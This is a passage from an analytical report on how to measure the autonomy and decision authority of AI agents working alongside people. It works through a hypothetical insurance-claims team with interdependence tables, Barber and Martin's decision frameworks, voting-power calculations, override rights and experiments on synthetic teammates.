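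In A, the count depends on whom the insurer holds responsible for wrong payments. If it is head office, the mismatch is between the agents and somebody outside the team. If it is the interviewer, the mismatch is inside the team, and it is worse than the approver's because the interviewer can't correct a decision. The agents have the same freedom in both cases, so a high count is a warning about how an organisation has assigned responsibility, and a rater should report it separately from the agents' autonomy.

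### Interdependence analysis

None of the eight measures directly shows what the agents in A need from the inspector. Johnson and Bradshaw had argued that autonomy levels leave out how the parties depend on each other. With colleagues, they later developed interdependence analysis, a method for identifying such needs (*Coactive Design*, 2014).

The analyst starts with an ordinary list of subtasks and adds the capacities that each one requires, such as knowledge, skills or the ability to sense something. The next columns contain the possible arrangements. Each has one performer, who mainly does the subtask, and one or more supporters, who could help. The analyst then gives everyone a colour:

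| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Has to help |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

Orange for a supporter marks a hard interdependence, where the subtask can't succeed without the supporter's help. Yellow and green mark soft interdependences, where the performer could manage alone but the team would do better working together. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft interdependences.

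The designer chooses which of these relationships to support and works out what each requires. Members may need to observe something about each other or the task, predict what another member will do, or direct another member's behaviour. In earlier work by Terrence Fong, a robot could avoid obstacles but could not always judge whether it could drive through one. A person could help, so the robot would be yellow as a performer and the person yellow as a supporter. The person has to see the obstacle (observability), the robot has to ask reliably before it goes ahead (predictability), and the person's answer has to change what the robot does (directability). Fong met these requirements with a handheld screen showing a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

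Johnson's team used the method in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition in which people remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. The team first tried to automate the grasping and lifting with a recorded script, but it kept failing. The robot could not verify its own grasp, and the script left the operator no chance to check it either. The team then changed the scripts so that the operator could see each step in advance and alter, repeat or skip it. In the competition's five hose runs, the operator used 50 scripts and intervened in half of them. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered from all eight failures.

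The team won with 52 points, beating the runner-up, which scored 39, and 24 other teams. The win can't show how much the method contributed, because the teams also differed in their software and people. Johnson and colleagues also concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method. The failed script is better evidence, because an analyst could have found the problem in the table's row for verifying the grasp before anyone tried to automate it.

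Here is a short version for A. The ratings are invented, and head office answers for the agents' work.

| Subtask | Performer and capacity | Answers for it | Support | What the support requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect damage | Inspector, green | Inspector | Agents, green: they can suggest what to look at | The inspector sees the suggestions before the visit |
| Interview claimant | Interviewer, green | Interviewer | None | Nothing |
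| Set price | Agents, orange | Head office | Inspector, orange: has to establish the damage | The agents can read the findings, know when to expect them and change the price accordingly |
| Screen for fraud | Agents, yellow | Head office | Interviewer, yellow: can explain odd details | The agents can read the interview, and the interviewer knows which details they need |
| Decide payment | Agents, orange | Head office | Inspector, orange: has to confirm the damage | The agents can read the findings and wait for them, and the findings can change the decision |

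This method can describe the inspector's role, which none of the autonomy scales could, because it allows for people supporting machines as well as the reverse. Johnson and colleagues' definition of directability covers orders, but also guidance, suggestions and information that will probably change what someone does, such as a warning. In that sense, the inspector directs the agents on every claim without having any authority over them.

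A rater can also use the table to check statements about autonomy. If the insurer advertised the agents as fully autonomous, their two orange entries would show that they can't price or decide a claim without the inspector. The table would not show how much the inspector's findings actually change the agents' decisions, since it records what the members could contribute.

It also leaves out permission. The full method considers other performers for each subtask, and the inspector might well get green for deciding payment, having seen the damage and knowing the policies. The colours wouldn't explain why the inspector doesn't decide. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) adds two dimensions. One is willingness, which can depend on the role. For example, a person may be happy to carry a heavy object with a robot but prefer to carry a light one alone.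 The other is external factors, including whether a member has permission to do the subtask. The extended table would show that the inspector is able to decide payment, and perhaps willing, but isn't allowed to.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues tested their version in two interviews with pairs of experts and a focus group of five, using a search and rescue scenario. They concluded that it had potential as a tool for decision-making and communication between teammates. They had few participants and took no measurements of a working team, so it is too early to say whether the extra columns improve teams.

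### Describing the team before scoring it

An interdependence table can run to dozens of rows and still leave out who leads the team or how long it will exist. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, offer a checklist for this. It starts with basic facts, such as the number of people and AI systems, the goal and what each member does, and then covers six characteristics from psychological research on human teams. On some reasonable assumptions, A and B would come out as follows:

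| Characteristic | Options | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Pooled (members contribute without interacting), sequential (one acts before the next), reciprocal (two go back and forth), intensive (all work jointly) | Sequential | Sequential |
| Roles | Functional (members can't swap), divisional (they can) | Functional | Functional |
| Leadership | External manager, designated member, temporary (rotates), distributed (several lead at once) | External manager | Designated member |
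| Communication | Hub-and-wheel (through one member), chain (up and down a hierarchy), star (free) | Hub-and-wheel | Chain |
| Location | Colocated, distributed, mixed | Distributed | Colocated |
| Life span | Ad hoc, long term | Long term | Long term |

The interdependence and leadership entries are worth rechecking in any real team. If the agents in A stopped reading the inspector's reports, the interdependence would be pooled at best. The leadership entry depends on where the direction comes from. The insurer writes A's policies from outside, and no member sets goals for the others, so "external manager" fits better than calling the agents leaders, even though they have the final say on payments.

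Hughes and Habli applied the characteristics to 54 experiments from 53 papers. The largest group, with 18 experiments, involved what they call AI assistants, where an AI system contributes, usually by making a recommendation, and a person makes the final decision. Team B is close to this type but has several agents. No experiment had an external manager or pooled interdependence, so their sample includes no team like A. However, they searched only for papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so they may have missed such teams in research on human-autonomy teaming. The first author also classified the experiments alone.

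Even so, they have a good argument for describing a team first. They doubt that a finding about shared leadership would carry over to a team where one person is always in charge, though researchers call both kinds human-AI teams. The same caution applies to scores. If teams A and B both scored 70 out of 100 on a measure of autonomy, a reader who didn't know that only one has an approver could easily think they were similar.

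The checklist can't replace the score, though, because arrangement C, with its active reviewer, has the same description as B in every row. Location and life span are also hard to apply to software, and Hughes and Habli left both out when they sorted the experiments into types.

### The agents' share of the work

A list of subtasks and who performs each one gives the share of the work that agents do, but that share may not be a good measure of their autonomy. In A, the agents do three of the five subtasks, or 60%.

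That figure depends heavily on how finely the rater divides the tasks, even if the team works in exactly the same way. Suppose the rater splits the inspection into taking photographs, measuring the damage, finding its cause and writing the report, and the interview into arranging it, holding it and writing it up. The people then have seven subtasks and the agents still have three, so the agents' share falls to 30%. If the rater instead leaves the people's work whole and lists the fraud screen as ten separate checks, the agents have 12 of the 14 subtasks, or 86%.

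Pritchett's group had the same problem with the percentage of functions that belong wholly to one party. They noted that the absolute values reflect the modeller's choices as much as the allocation, and relied on comparisons within one model. A rater could likewise fix the list of subtasks and track the agents' share over time. This works while the tasks stay the same, but Dekker and Woods point out that automation tends to change them.

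Measuring the division of work in hours avoids the problem of cutting the work into units, but it makes the result depend on speed. If an inspection takes 45 minutes and an interview takes 30, the people in A spend 1,250 hours on 1,000 claims. If the agents need two minutes of computing per claim, they spend about 33 hours, under 3% of the total. If faster hardware halved their time, their share would fall to little more than 1%, and they would look less autonomous because they had become quicker.

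The agents' share of the output depends on what the rater counts as output. The agents in A make 100% of the payment decisions, but if the rater counts every report, price, fraud result and decision as one item, they produce 3,000 of the 5,000 items, or 60%. The share also depends on who gets credit for a decision. In B, the agents' share of the decisions is 98% if the rater credits the person only with reversals, and zero if the rater credits each decision to whoever approves it.

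A small share of the work can also be essential. In the robot competition, the operator gave 99% of arm commands through a convenient virtual arm and only 1% by controlling the joints individually. According to Johnson and colleagues, three of the five hose runs would have failed without that 1%.

Shares of work are still useful for other purposes. An insurer that wants to know how many inspectors to hire needs the hours, and one planning training needs the list of subtasks. But autonomy also depends on who chose the division of work, which none of the shares measure. In one version of A, the insurer requires an inspection for every claim. In another, the agents decide which properties the inspector should visit and happen to choose all 1,000. The subtasks, hours and output are identical in both versions, although in the second the agents could have cancelled every visit.

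## Measuring who has the authority to decide

In one version of arrangement A the insurer requires every inspection, and in the other the agents choose them. To tell the two versions apart, a rater has to ask who was entitled to make each decision and who then had to carry it out.

K. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, worked out a way to measure who has the authority to decide in teams of software agents. Their method also suits human-AI teams because any member may give the orders, and because it rates people and machines the same way.

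### Autonomy for one goal at a time

Barber and Martin, in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, rate an agent's autonomy separately for each goal it actively pursues. Its autonomy for a goal is the degree to which it decides how to pursue that goal "free from intervention by any other agent", human or artificial.

They use a thermostat to explain why the two goals have to be separate. The thermostat autonomously keeps a room within a temperature range, but it doesn't choose the range. On this account, people who argue about whether a thermostat is autonomous are really arguing about which goal matters more.

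No agent is free from every kind of intervention, so Barber and Martin distinguish three:

- Changing the agent's environment. A builder who repairs a roof before anyone has inspected it does this to the claims agents.
- Influencing the agent's beliefs. The inspector does this by reporting that a burst pipe caused the damage.
- Setting the agent's goals or tasks. Head office would do this by ordering the agents to pay a particular claim.

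A single message can affect agents' goals, beliefs and environment. When head office orders agents to pay a claim, the order changes their goals, but they also learn that head office wants the claim paid, and sending the order slightly changes their environment. Barber and Martin suggest classifying each interaction by its main effect, which for an order is the effect on goals.

Under their definition, an agent loses autonomy only when others set its goals or tasks. They reason that any oversight or control that leads to action must change what the agent sets out to do. The slides for the same work, Barber, Martin and Graser's *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (2002), treat the other two as separate dimensions, called environmental isolation and incredulity.

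Barber and Martin admit that it can be hard to tell which intervention caused a change in an agent, especially for an observer who doesn't know how the agent works internally. An insurer that buys its agents from a software company often won't know this, but it can still look up who is allowed to give them orders, which is most of the information needed to rate authority.

### Who decides, for which goals, and who must carry it out

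Martin and Barber (2006), in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, describe the authority in a team with frameworks made of three sets, written (D, G, C). D contains the members who make the decisions, G the goals they decide about, and C the members who must carry the decisions out. Members of D make decisions by creating subgoals, choosing among them and assigning them. Each goal can have only one framework at a time, but a member can belong to many frameworks and have a different position in each.

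The positions have names:

| Position of a member | Who decides | Who must carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Command-driven | Others | The member, perhaps with others |
| True consensus | The member and others, with equal power | Exactly those who decide |
| Locally autonomous | The member alone, for a goal of its own | The member alone |
| Master | The member alone | At least one other member |

The slides by Barber and colleagues use a spectrum from 0 to 1, with command-driven at 0, consensus in between, and locally autonomous and master both at 1. *A Dynamic Coordination Mechanism Using Adjustable Autonomy*, by van der Vecht, Dignum and colleagues, describes the number as a member's share in the group's decision-making. If so, each member of a consensus group of four equal members would score 1/4.

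A master scores no higher than a member who works alone, because the number measures only freedom from other members. A rater who wants to know about power over others also has to look at C.

*Sensible Agents* (Barber, Goel and colleagues, 2000) demonstrates these positions with naval radars. Each agent manages one ship's radar and tries to find a frequency on which other radars don't interfere with it. A locally autonomous agent searches alone and treats the other ships' frequencies as fixed. A master first picks its own frequency, ignoring those of its followers, and then assigns one to each follower. The followers must accept the assignment but can report back if they still have interference.

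In a consensus group, every agent draws up a full plan for all the radars, as if it were the master, and estimates how much interference would remain. The agents then adopt the plan with the lowest estimate. The members formally have equal power, but each bases its estimate on its own model of the world. An agent with an overly optimistic model could therefore have its plans chosen repeatedly while its score stayed the same as everyone else's. A human-AI team that picked whichever proposal had the best forecast would have the same weakness.

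### Arrangement A, goal by goal

The simplest way to score arrangement A is to treat its four agents as one party. Barber and Martin would count an instruction from one agent to another as an intervention, but in this report agents' autonomy concerns only interventions by people. If the four agents decided prices by consensus, each would score 1/4 individually, but as one party they would score 1 because no person would have a share in the decision.

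In the table, 0 means a member must carry out what others decide. A dash means the member doesn't pursue the goal, so there is nothing to score.

| Goal | Who decides | Who must carry it out | Agents | Inspector | Interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the damage | Inspector | Inspector | – | 1 | – |
| Interview the claimant | Interviewer | Interviewer | – | – | 1 |
| Set the price | Agents | Agents | 1 | – | – |
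| Screen for fraud | Agents | Agents | 1 | – | – |
| Decide payment | Agents | Agents | 1 | – | – |
| Choose properties to visit, if the insurer requires every visit | Insurer | Inspector | – | 0 | – |
| Choose properties to visit, if the agents select them | Agents | Inspector | 1 | 0 | – |

The last two rows are alternatives, one for each version of A. Measuring shares of the work could not distinguish these versions. The inspector scores 0 for the choice of property in both, but takes orders from the insurer in one and from the agents in the other.

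In arrangement B, the approver can change any payment decision in either direction, so the approver alone decides and scores 1. The agents score 0 for payment because their recommendations only influence the approver's beliefs, much as the inspector's report influences the agents' beliefs in A. Arrangement C gets the same scores as B.

Like B's low EASA level, the agents' 0 describes only their authority, so it should not change with how often the approver agrees.

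The scores also depend on the list of goals, just as the shares of work depended on the list of subtasks. In *Towards a set of Measures for Evaluating Software Agent Autonomy*, Alonso, Fuertes and colleagues report that Barber and Martin suggested using the mean or sum of the scores over all goals as an agent's overall autonomy, but left this outside their study. In A, the agents' mean is 1 whether or not they choose the inspector's visits, so the mean doesn't show the difference that appears in the last two rows.

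### Does the inspector's report count as an intervention?

The agents in A largely follow the inspector's findings, but Barber and Martin would class the report as an influence on the agents' beliefs, not an intervention in their decisions. In the 2006 article, they say that this kind of influence affects autonomy only indirectly, because an agent still has to interpret whatever it is told.

Van der Vecht and colleagues disagree. They think an agent without control over its own beliefs can hardly be called autonomous, and they relate its autonomy to how much outside influence it allows on its decisions. In their simulation, one coordinator and four firefighters had to put out fires. Obedient firefighters followed the coordinator's orders, while fully autonomous ones ignored the coordinator and acted on what they could see.

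The table gives the time until all the fires were out, so lower is better:

| Situation | Obedient | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Fires spread evenly | 38.7 | 36.8 |
| Fires spread evenly, but the coordinator sees only half the area at once | 66.6 | 36.8 |
| Fires spread unevenly | 69.8 | 93.8 |

In the last situation, some of the autonomous firefighters could see no fire and did nothing. The coordinator knew where the fires were.

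If information counted as a loss of autonomy in a team like A, claims agents that ignored the inspector would become more autonomous, but they would have to decide without knowing whether the house was damaged. The most autonomous agents would tend to be the worst informed, which seems to be a reason against counting information this way. Van der Vecht and colleagues instead want agents to decide for themselves, case by case, which influences to allow. But a rater who combined orders and information in one number could not distinguish an agent that takes orders from one that reads reports.

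*Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures* (Huber, 1999) proposes a separate number for beliefs, which would avoid this problem. It is the number of steps on the shortest route from an outside influence to the agent's beliefs, where a step is either a piece of reasoning or a change in how the agent represents the information. Zero means outsiders have a direct path into the agent's beliefs, and infinity means nothing from outside can reach them, which Huber thinks would probably indicate a "completely sociopathic agent".

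By this measure, an agent that copies "damage confirmed" straight into the claim file has little autonomy of belief, while one that first compares the report with photographs and weather records has more. However, Huber's steps are only opportunities to reject information, so an agent could go through ten of them and still accept every report it received. The count also requires identifiable steps. Huber's example program had explicit lists of beliefs, goals and plans, but it is much less clear what would count as a step inside a language model.

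For authority, a simpler test follows from something Barber and Martin say about orders. A member with authority over another doesn't have to convince the other that a task needs doing, and can just assign it. So a rater can ask whether the inspector has to convince the agents. In A the answer is yes. The agents refused 40 claims in which the inspector had confirmed damage and paid 20 in which the inspector had not, so they were evidently free to depart from the findings. (If they had followed every finding, that would not prove that they had to. They might have found every report convincing.)

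Now suppose the insurer adds a rule that the agents must refuse any claim unless the inspector confirms the damage. The inspector would then have a veto, with the power to block any payment, whatever the agents thought, but not to force one. The inspector's reports could stay the same word for word, so a rater would find the veto in the insurer's rules rather than in the reports.

### Votes, vetoes and agents that agree

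Martin and Barber use three sets that cannot represent a veto, and they leave vetoes to future work, along with requirements for supervision and sign-off. The Banzhaf index, a measure from voting theory, can account for vetoes. A member's index is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which that member's vote would change the result.

With the inspector's veto, a payment needs both the inspector and the agents to say yes. The inspector is decisive only when the agents say yes, which is 1 of 2 cases. The same is true of the agents. In B, the approver is decisive in 2 of 2 cases and the agents in none, which agrees with the earlier scores.

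The index is more informative for larger groups. Suppose the insurer sends disputed claims to a panel of two people and three agents, who decide by majority. For any one member, the other four can vote in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways. The member is decisive only if those four split two against two, and there are six ways to choose which two vote yes. Each person and each agent is therefore decisive in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5%.

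This assumes that all five vote independently. If the three agents always vote alike, they have a majority by themselves, and neither person is ever decisive. Each person still has one of the five votes, and would still have a share of 1/5 on the 0-to-1 spectrum. Three agents that run on the same model and read the same file could come close to always voting alike without anyone planning it.

Real agents will probably agree often but not always, and a rater can work out what that does to the people's power. A person on this panel can be decisive only when the agents split two to one and the other person sides with the agent in the minority. If the agents split in a share *s* of cases, and the other person is equally likely to vote either way whatever the agents do, then

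chance that a given person is decisive = *s* / 2.

Independent agents split in three quarters of cases, and each person is decisive in half of those, which gives 37.5% again. If the agents split on 60 of 1,000 claims, each person is decisive on about 30, or 3% of the total. A rater can therefore learn a good deal about the people's power from the panel's records of how often the agents disagreed with each other.

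The two people can gain some power by always voting together. If the agents vote independently, the people then decide the result whenever the agents split, which happens in 6 of 8 cases. Voting together doesn't help if the agents always agree with each other.

The insurer could also require that any majority for a payment include at least one person. Even with three identical agents, each person would then be decisive in 1 of 4 cases, when the agents vote yes and the other person votes no. But this would only let the people block payments, and they still couldn't overturn the agents' vote to refuse one.

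A low figure can be harmless. The agents may agree with each other because most claims are clear, and then the people will usually agree with them too. No single vote is decisive when all five are the same. Cases in which both people vote against all three agents are more revealing, because the people lose every one of them under simple majority rule. The insurer may not mind two such claims a year, but 200 would mean that the agents regularly overrule the only people on the panel.

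The index also measures only votes. A panel member who persuades the others before the vote may have far more influence on the result than an index of 6 in 16 indicates, just as the inspector in A has influence without a vote.

### Rights to stop, refuse and reassign

Team members may have rights over others' decisions as well as the right to make their own. In *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses (a US defence research organisation), Alberts (2017) describes autonomy in terms of the decisions delegated to a person or machine and any power to override them. At full autonomy, nobody can override the decisions. One degree lower, someone can override them under certain conditions. Near the bottom of the scale, a person watches continuously with their hands on the controls.

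Alberts stresses that an override requires monitoring, and that monitoring requires access to information. Without them, a right to stop can be of little use. If the inspector in A could cancel any payment within an hour of the decision, but the agents made their decisions overnight and told the inspector in the morning, every deadline would have passed. A rater should therefore record who holds the right, how long it lasts, and what its holder can see. Whether anyone uses the right is a separate matter.

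The right to refuse a task is easiest to see in Martin and Barber's software. Its agents commit to a framework beforehand, so they must carry out assigned tasks and are penalized if they refuse. An agent may also leave the framework by telling the others. It doesn't need permission, but it receives a penalty for breaking its commitment. That penalty can be anything from 0 to 4, and in the experiments it was 2 for any framework with more than one member.

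People at work are in a similar position, except that the consequences of refusing can be much worse. An inspector who can turn down a visit by pressing a button has a real right to refuse. That right is weaker if refusing means losing a day's pay, and it hardly exists if refusing means dismissal. All three inspectors would score 0 for the choice of property, so the penalty for refusing needs its own line.

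The right to reassign is the right to change who makes a decision or who must carry it out. In A it belongs to the insurer, which could take payment decisions away from the agents at any time. In Martin and Barber's software it belongs to the members, who propose new frameworks to each other and accept or reject them, even during the work. Alberts notes that coalition partners, who are outside each other's chain of command, have to negotiate decision rights or let them emerge. Peers in a mixed team have no chain of command between them either. If the insurer has never specified who may reassign an inspection, the rater may find that the agents reassign inspections simply because they run the calendar.

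Alberts reports that, according to case studies and anecdotal evidence, commanders and their staff usually believe their chosen form of command is working as intended when a different one is in use. An insurance manager could easily make the same mistake about a team of agents, which is one reason not to rely on written rules alone.

### When agents direct people

If the agents in A choose the visits, they have authority over a person. The inspector is then command-driven for the choice of property but locally autonomous for the inspection. *Goal and Responsibility Allocation in Sensible Agent-Based Systems* (McKay and Barber, 1998) separates owning a goal from planning for it. A command-driven agent in that paper still owns its goal after a master has taken over the planning. Likewise, inspecting houses is still the inspector's job, even though the agents plan the visits.

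A master is strictly a single decision-maker, so the four agents fit the label only if they are counted as one party. If they decided jointly where to send the inspector, none of Martin and Barber's named positions would describe them. Even true consensus would not fit, because it requires those who decide to also do the work.

Message logs can reveal such authority when nobody has written it down. Alonso and colleagues propose a measure of an agent's independence based on the messages it receives:

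executive messages ratio = 1 − (messages that require an action / all messages received).

The ratio was designed for software, but it works for people too. Suppose the agents send the inspector 1,000 instructions to visit a property and 250 messages with background information over 1,000 claims. The inspector's ratio is 1 − 1,000/1,250 = 0.2. The agents receive 2,000 reports from the two people and no instructions, so their ratio is 1. If the insurer required the visits instead, the agents would send the inspector only the 250 background messages, and the inspector's ratio towards them would also be 1.

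The ratio also avoids the ambiguity in ALFUS's human-independence axis, because reports and instructions both count as messages but only instructions lower the score.

Counting instructions gives an instruction to visit one house the same weight as an instruction to stop all visits for a month. The wording of a message can also mislead the rater. "Could you look at the roof?" sounds like a request, but it is an order if the inspector may not refuse, so the rater needs to know whether the inspector has that right before counting anything.

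Agents that give orders still depend on whoever carries them out. Alonso and colleagues describe another measure by Huber, of an agent's social dependence, which takes into account both the tasks that others impose on the agent and the tasks that it has passed to peers or imposed on subordinates and needs them to complete. The agents in A may decide where the inspector goes each day, but they can't set a price until the inspector has been to the house.

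## Experiments on people and machines working as equals

Researchers have run few experiments in which people and machines share the work and nobody is in charge, though they often call machines teammates. The closest experiments are useful for trying out measures of work and authority because the researchers recorded in detail what each team member did.

### A synthetic pilot in a crew of three

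In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) had three-member crews fly a simulated drone to photograph targets. The navigator and photographer were people in every crew. The pilot was a machine in ten crews, an inexperienced person in another ten, and an experimenter playing an experienced pilot in the last ten.

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the same experiment in more detail. The 30 crews included 70 participants, and each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, communicating by text. For each target, the navigator told the pilot what was coming up, the pilot and the photographer negotiated an altitude and airspeed, and the photographer reported whether the photo was good. The synthetic pilot was a model of human cognition with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It could not understand everything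 people might type, so the navigator and the photographer had to follow a template when they wrote to it.

The navigator planned the route and set limits on speed and altitude, so the three team members were not quite peers, although nobody supervised the pilot. On Barber and Martin's scale, the navigator scores 1 for the route, and the pilot, who has to fly it, scores 0.

The scores for altitude and airspeed depend on how the negotiations ended. If the pilot and the photographer had to agree, each scores 1/2. If the pilot made the final decision, the pilot scores 1 and the photographer only had influence. The message logs could help show which was the case. If the photographer asked for a particular altitude 50 times and the pilot flew at a different one 10 of those times, without any further agreement, the pilot was evidently free to refuse.

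Cooke and colleagues were more interested in coordination. Two experimenters rated crews from 1 to 5 on whether the right information reached the right member clearly and on time. Crews with the synthetic pilot and those with the inexperienced human pilot both averaged about 2.25, while crews with the experienced pilot averaged 3.17. The two experimenters agreed only moderately, so small differences between crews would not mean much.

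In an earlier experiment on the same task, the researchers also used a measure of timing. For each target, let *I* be the time when the navigator passes on the information, *N* the time when the pilot and the photographer negotiate, and *F* the time of the photographer's feedback. Then

coordination score = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*).

If the information comes at minute 2, the negotiation at minute 4 and the feedback at minute 6, the score is 4/2 = 2. A score below 1 means the members negotiated before they had the information. The score in this example would be 2 whether the pilot gave in to the photographer or overruled them, so a rater can't use it to measure authority.

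In the synthetic pilot experiment, the first two scores start at 1,000 and lose points for errors and delays.

| | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced human pilot | Experienced pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first and last mission | 5.5, 5.8 | 14.2, 7.4 | 17.9, 12.7 |
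| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The difference in crew scores between the synthetic and the inexperienced pilots was not statistically significant.

All three kinds of crew divided the work in the same way, and every pilot had the same authority, so a rating based only on those two things would be the same for all three, even though the crews worked together quite differently. The crews with the experienced pilot, who followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right moment, did best. This suggests that a member can improve a team's coordination a good deal without having any authority over the others. However, the experienced pilot also flew better, so these crews' better results were not due to the script alone.

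Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with the synthetic pilot did more "pulling" (asking for information) than "pushing" (offering it unasked), but their counts only partly support this. These crews gave the fewest status updates and repeated the most requests, and they didn't ask fewer questions with practice. However, they asked fewer questions than the all-human crews in both the first and the last mission. It may be more accurate to say that they exchanged less information of both kinds and that their members didn't learn to anticipate each other's needs.

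In four missions, technical faults stopped the synthetic pilot from interacting with the crew at all, even when people wrote to it correctly and on time. Cooke and colleagues treated the scores for these missions as missing and estimated them statistically. A rater would need to do something similar, because an agent that doesn't respond to anyone would look very independent if the rater only counted how often other members changed its course.

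The earlier experiment also tested what people do when they merely believe that a teammate is a machine. A person flew the drone in all 20 crews, but the researchers told half the crews that the pilot was synthetic. Those crews made 696 suggestions to each other, such as telling the pilot to speed up, compared with 511 in the other crews. Nearly all came from the navigators and photographers, and Cooke and colleagues think these people felt a greater need for control when they thought they were working with a machine.

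The evidence for this is weak. The overall difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. When the researchers asked afterwards, 90% of the navigators and photographers in the supposedly synthetic crews said they had suspected that the pilot was human, although the question may have given some of them the idea. If the effect is real, a count of suggestions or instructions partly reflects what people believe about an agent, because they might direct it more than they would a person with the same rights.

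### Fixed roles or an operator in charge

The drone experiment changed the pilot but kept the crew's authority constant, while a 2019 experiment varied both the teammate and the authority. Twenty-four people each worked with a teammate to defend a base using several simulated unmanned vehicles. The teammate was another person for some and autonomous software for others.

Each person completed four 30-minute trials, working in two team structures on both a simpler and a more complex mission. In the operator-driven structure, the operator exercised supervisory control. In the role-driven structure, the members worked as a team, with tasks divided by role.

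The role-driven teams performed better on every measure and had a lower workload. Performance did not differ between human and autonomous teammates, but pairs of people communicated more and rated their teammates higher on trust and reliability.

In Barber and Martin's terms, the operator is a master in the operator-driven trials, while in the role-driven trials each member is closer to locally autonomous for its own role's tasks. The autonomous teammate therefore had more autonomy in the role-driven trials, a difference that a rating of the software alone would not show. A rater would also want to know whether the operator could still overrule the teammate in those trials, since having its own role doesn't rule that out.

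The comparison between the structures is more reliable than the one between human and autonomous teammates, because every participant worked in both structures but with only one kind of teammate. Each group was so small that a real difference between the two kinds of teammate could easily have gone unnoticed.

The experiment also changed both the division of tasks and the relationship between the members. The workload may have fallen because nobody had to supervise or because the role-driven division of tasks was better. Adding a third structure, in which the operator assigns exactly the tasks that the roles would have assigned, could help separate these explanations. This is the same problem as with the two versions of arrangement A, where the inspector visits the same 1,000 properties whether the insurer or the agents decide on the visits.

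### How many team studies involve peers?

Experiments like these are rare. Hughes and Habli, who sorted 54 experiments by the type of team, also recorded what the people and the AI systems did in each. They distinguish managing others, which means directing or overseeing them with authority, from advising others, which means giving expert support without authority over the person who receives it. The numbers of experiments are almost mirror images:

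| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Managed others | 20 | 2 |
| Advised others | 4 | 32 |

The 20 probably understates how often people were in charge. In the 18 experiments with AI assistants, the person always made the final decision, but Hughes and Habli counted the person as managing in only 8 of them. They did so, for example, when people adjusted an AI system's estimate of a house price, but not when people saw an AI system's label for a picture and then chose their own. These cases are the same for a rating of authority, because the person could disregard the AI system in both.

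Their leadership data initially seem to show more teams working as peers. One designated member led the team in 29 of the 54 experiments, several members shared the lead in 22, and the lead rotated in 3.

But shared leadership doesn't always include the machine. In one of the 22 experiments, four people and an AI system took a multiple-choice quiz. The people decided whether to consult the AI system and gave the group's final answer, so they shared leadership only among themselves. Another experiment resembles the synthetic pilot study, except that the AI system was the navigator and people were the pilot and the photographer. Hughes and Habli classified leadership there as shared because each member led their own part of the task, an arrangement much closer to a team of peers.

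A stricter count would include only the seven teams whose members shared the lead and could also do each other's jobs. Four of these teams had one person and one AI system, usually playing a video game together, and three were larger. Even so, the AI system's work in two of the larger teams included advising the others.

This count is too strict in another way, since peers don't need to be interchangeable. The inspector in A, for example, is a peer who can't do the agents' work. Depending on the definition, roughly 7 to 22 of the 54 experiments involved something like peers.

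The teams also differed from A in membership. In 34 of the experiments, one person worked with one AI system. The others had either several people with one system or one person with several systems. Because no experiment had several people and several systems, none can show what happens when agents agree among themselves and outvote the people, or when two people give the agents conflicting reports.

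This limits what a rater can borrow from the research. A finding about trust or performance in "human-AI teams" is more likely to come from something like B or C, where a person decides after receiving the machine's input, than from something like A. There is also no good basis yet for saying what score is normal for a team of peers, whether for messages, edits or anything else.

The word "teammate" in a title doesn't reliably show that people and machines worked as equals either. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, each participant monitored four agent teammates searching for targets. Depending on the condition, the agents only detected objects, suggested what they were, marked them for the person to confirm or change, or marked them and left the person free to step in. The conditions come from the ten-level scale, so the experiment compared four degrees of supervision.

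### Who edits and who delegates

Experiments with language-model agents can record shared work in much finer detail. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired people with either another person or an AI agent to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The latest version of the paper, from October 2026, covers 2,234 participants and 11,024 ads. In a shared workspace, either partner could send messages, write and edit the text, and choose or generate images. The software logged every keystroke, message and edit.

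The agent could do everything that a person could except submit an ad. The two were nearly equal in skills and access, but the person had more authority, because only the person could submit the agent's ads and could change them first. The person's role is closer to the collaborator in Feng and colleagues' five roles, who shares the work but can take over at any time, than to a peer like the inspector. Someone who submitted the agent's ads without reading them would be a nominal approver.

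Teams with an agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than human pairs did. People in these teams sent 56% more messages and delegated 17% more work to their partner. A larger share of their messages was about the task, especially suggestions, instructions, priorities and plans, while human pairs sent a larger share of social and emotional messages.

The messages suggest that people had partly switched from doing the work to directing it. A rater who looked only at the edits might conclude instead that the agents had taken over the writing. The difference matters a lot when rating the agents' autonomy, and an invented example shows how to tell the two changes apart.

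Suppose three people each have an ad that needs ten changes:

- Ana makes all ten changes by hand.
- Ben types ten exact instructions, and the agent makes the changes.
- Chloe types "make this better", and the agent chooses and makes ten changes.

The agent's share of the edits is 0% with Ana and 100% with both Ben and Chloe. This share measures only who typed the changes. Ana and Ben each decided on every change themselves, whereas the agent made Chloe's decisions for her.

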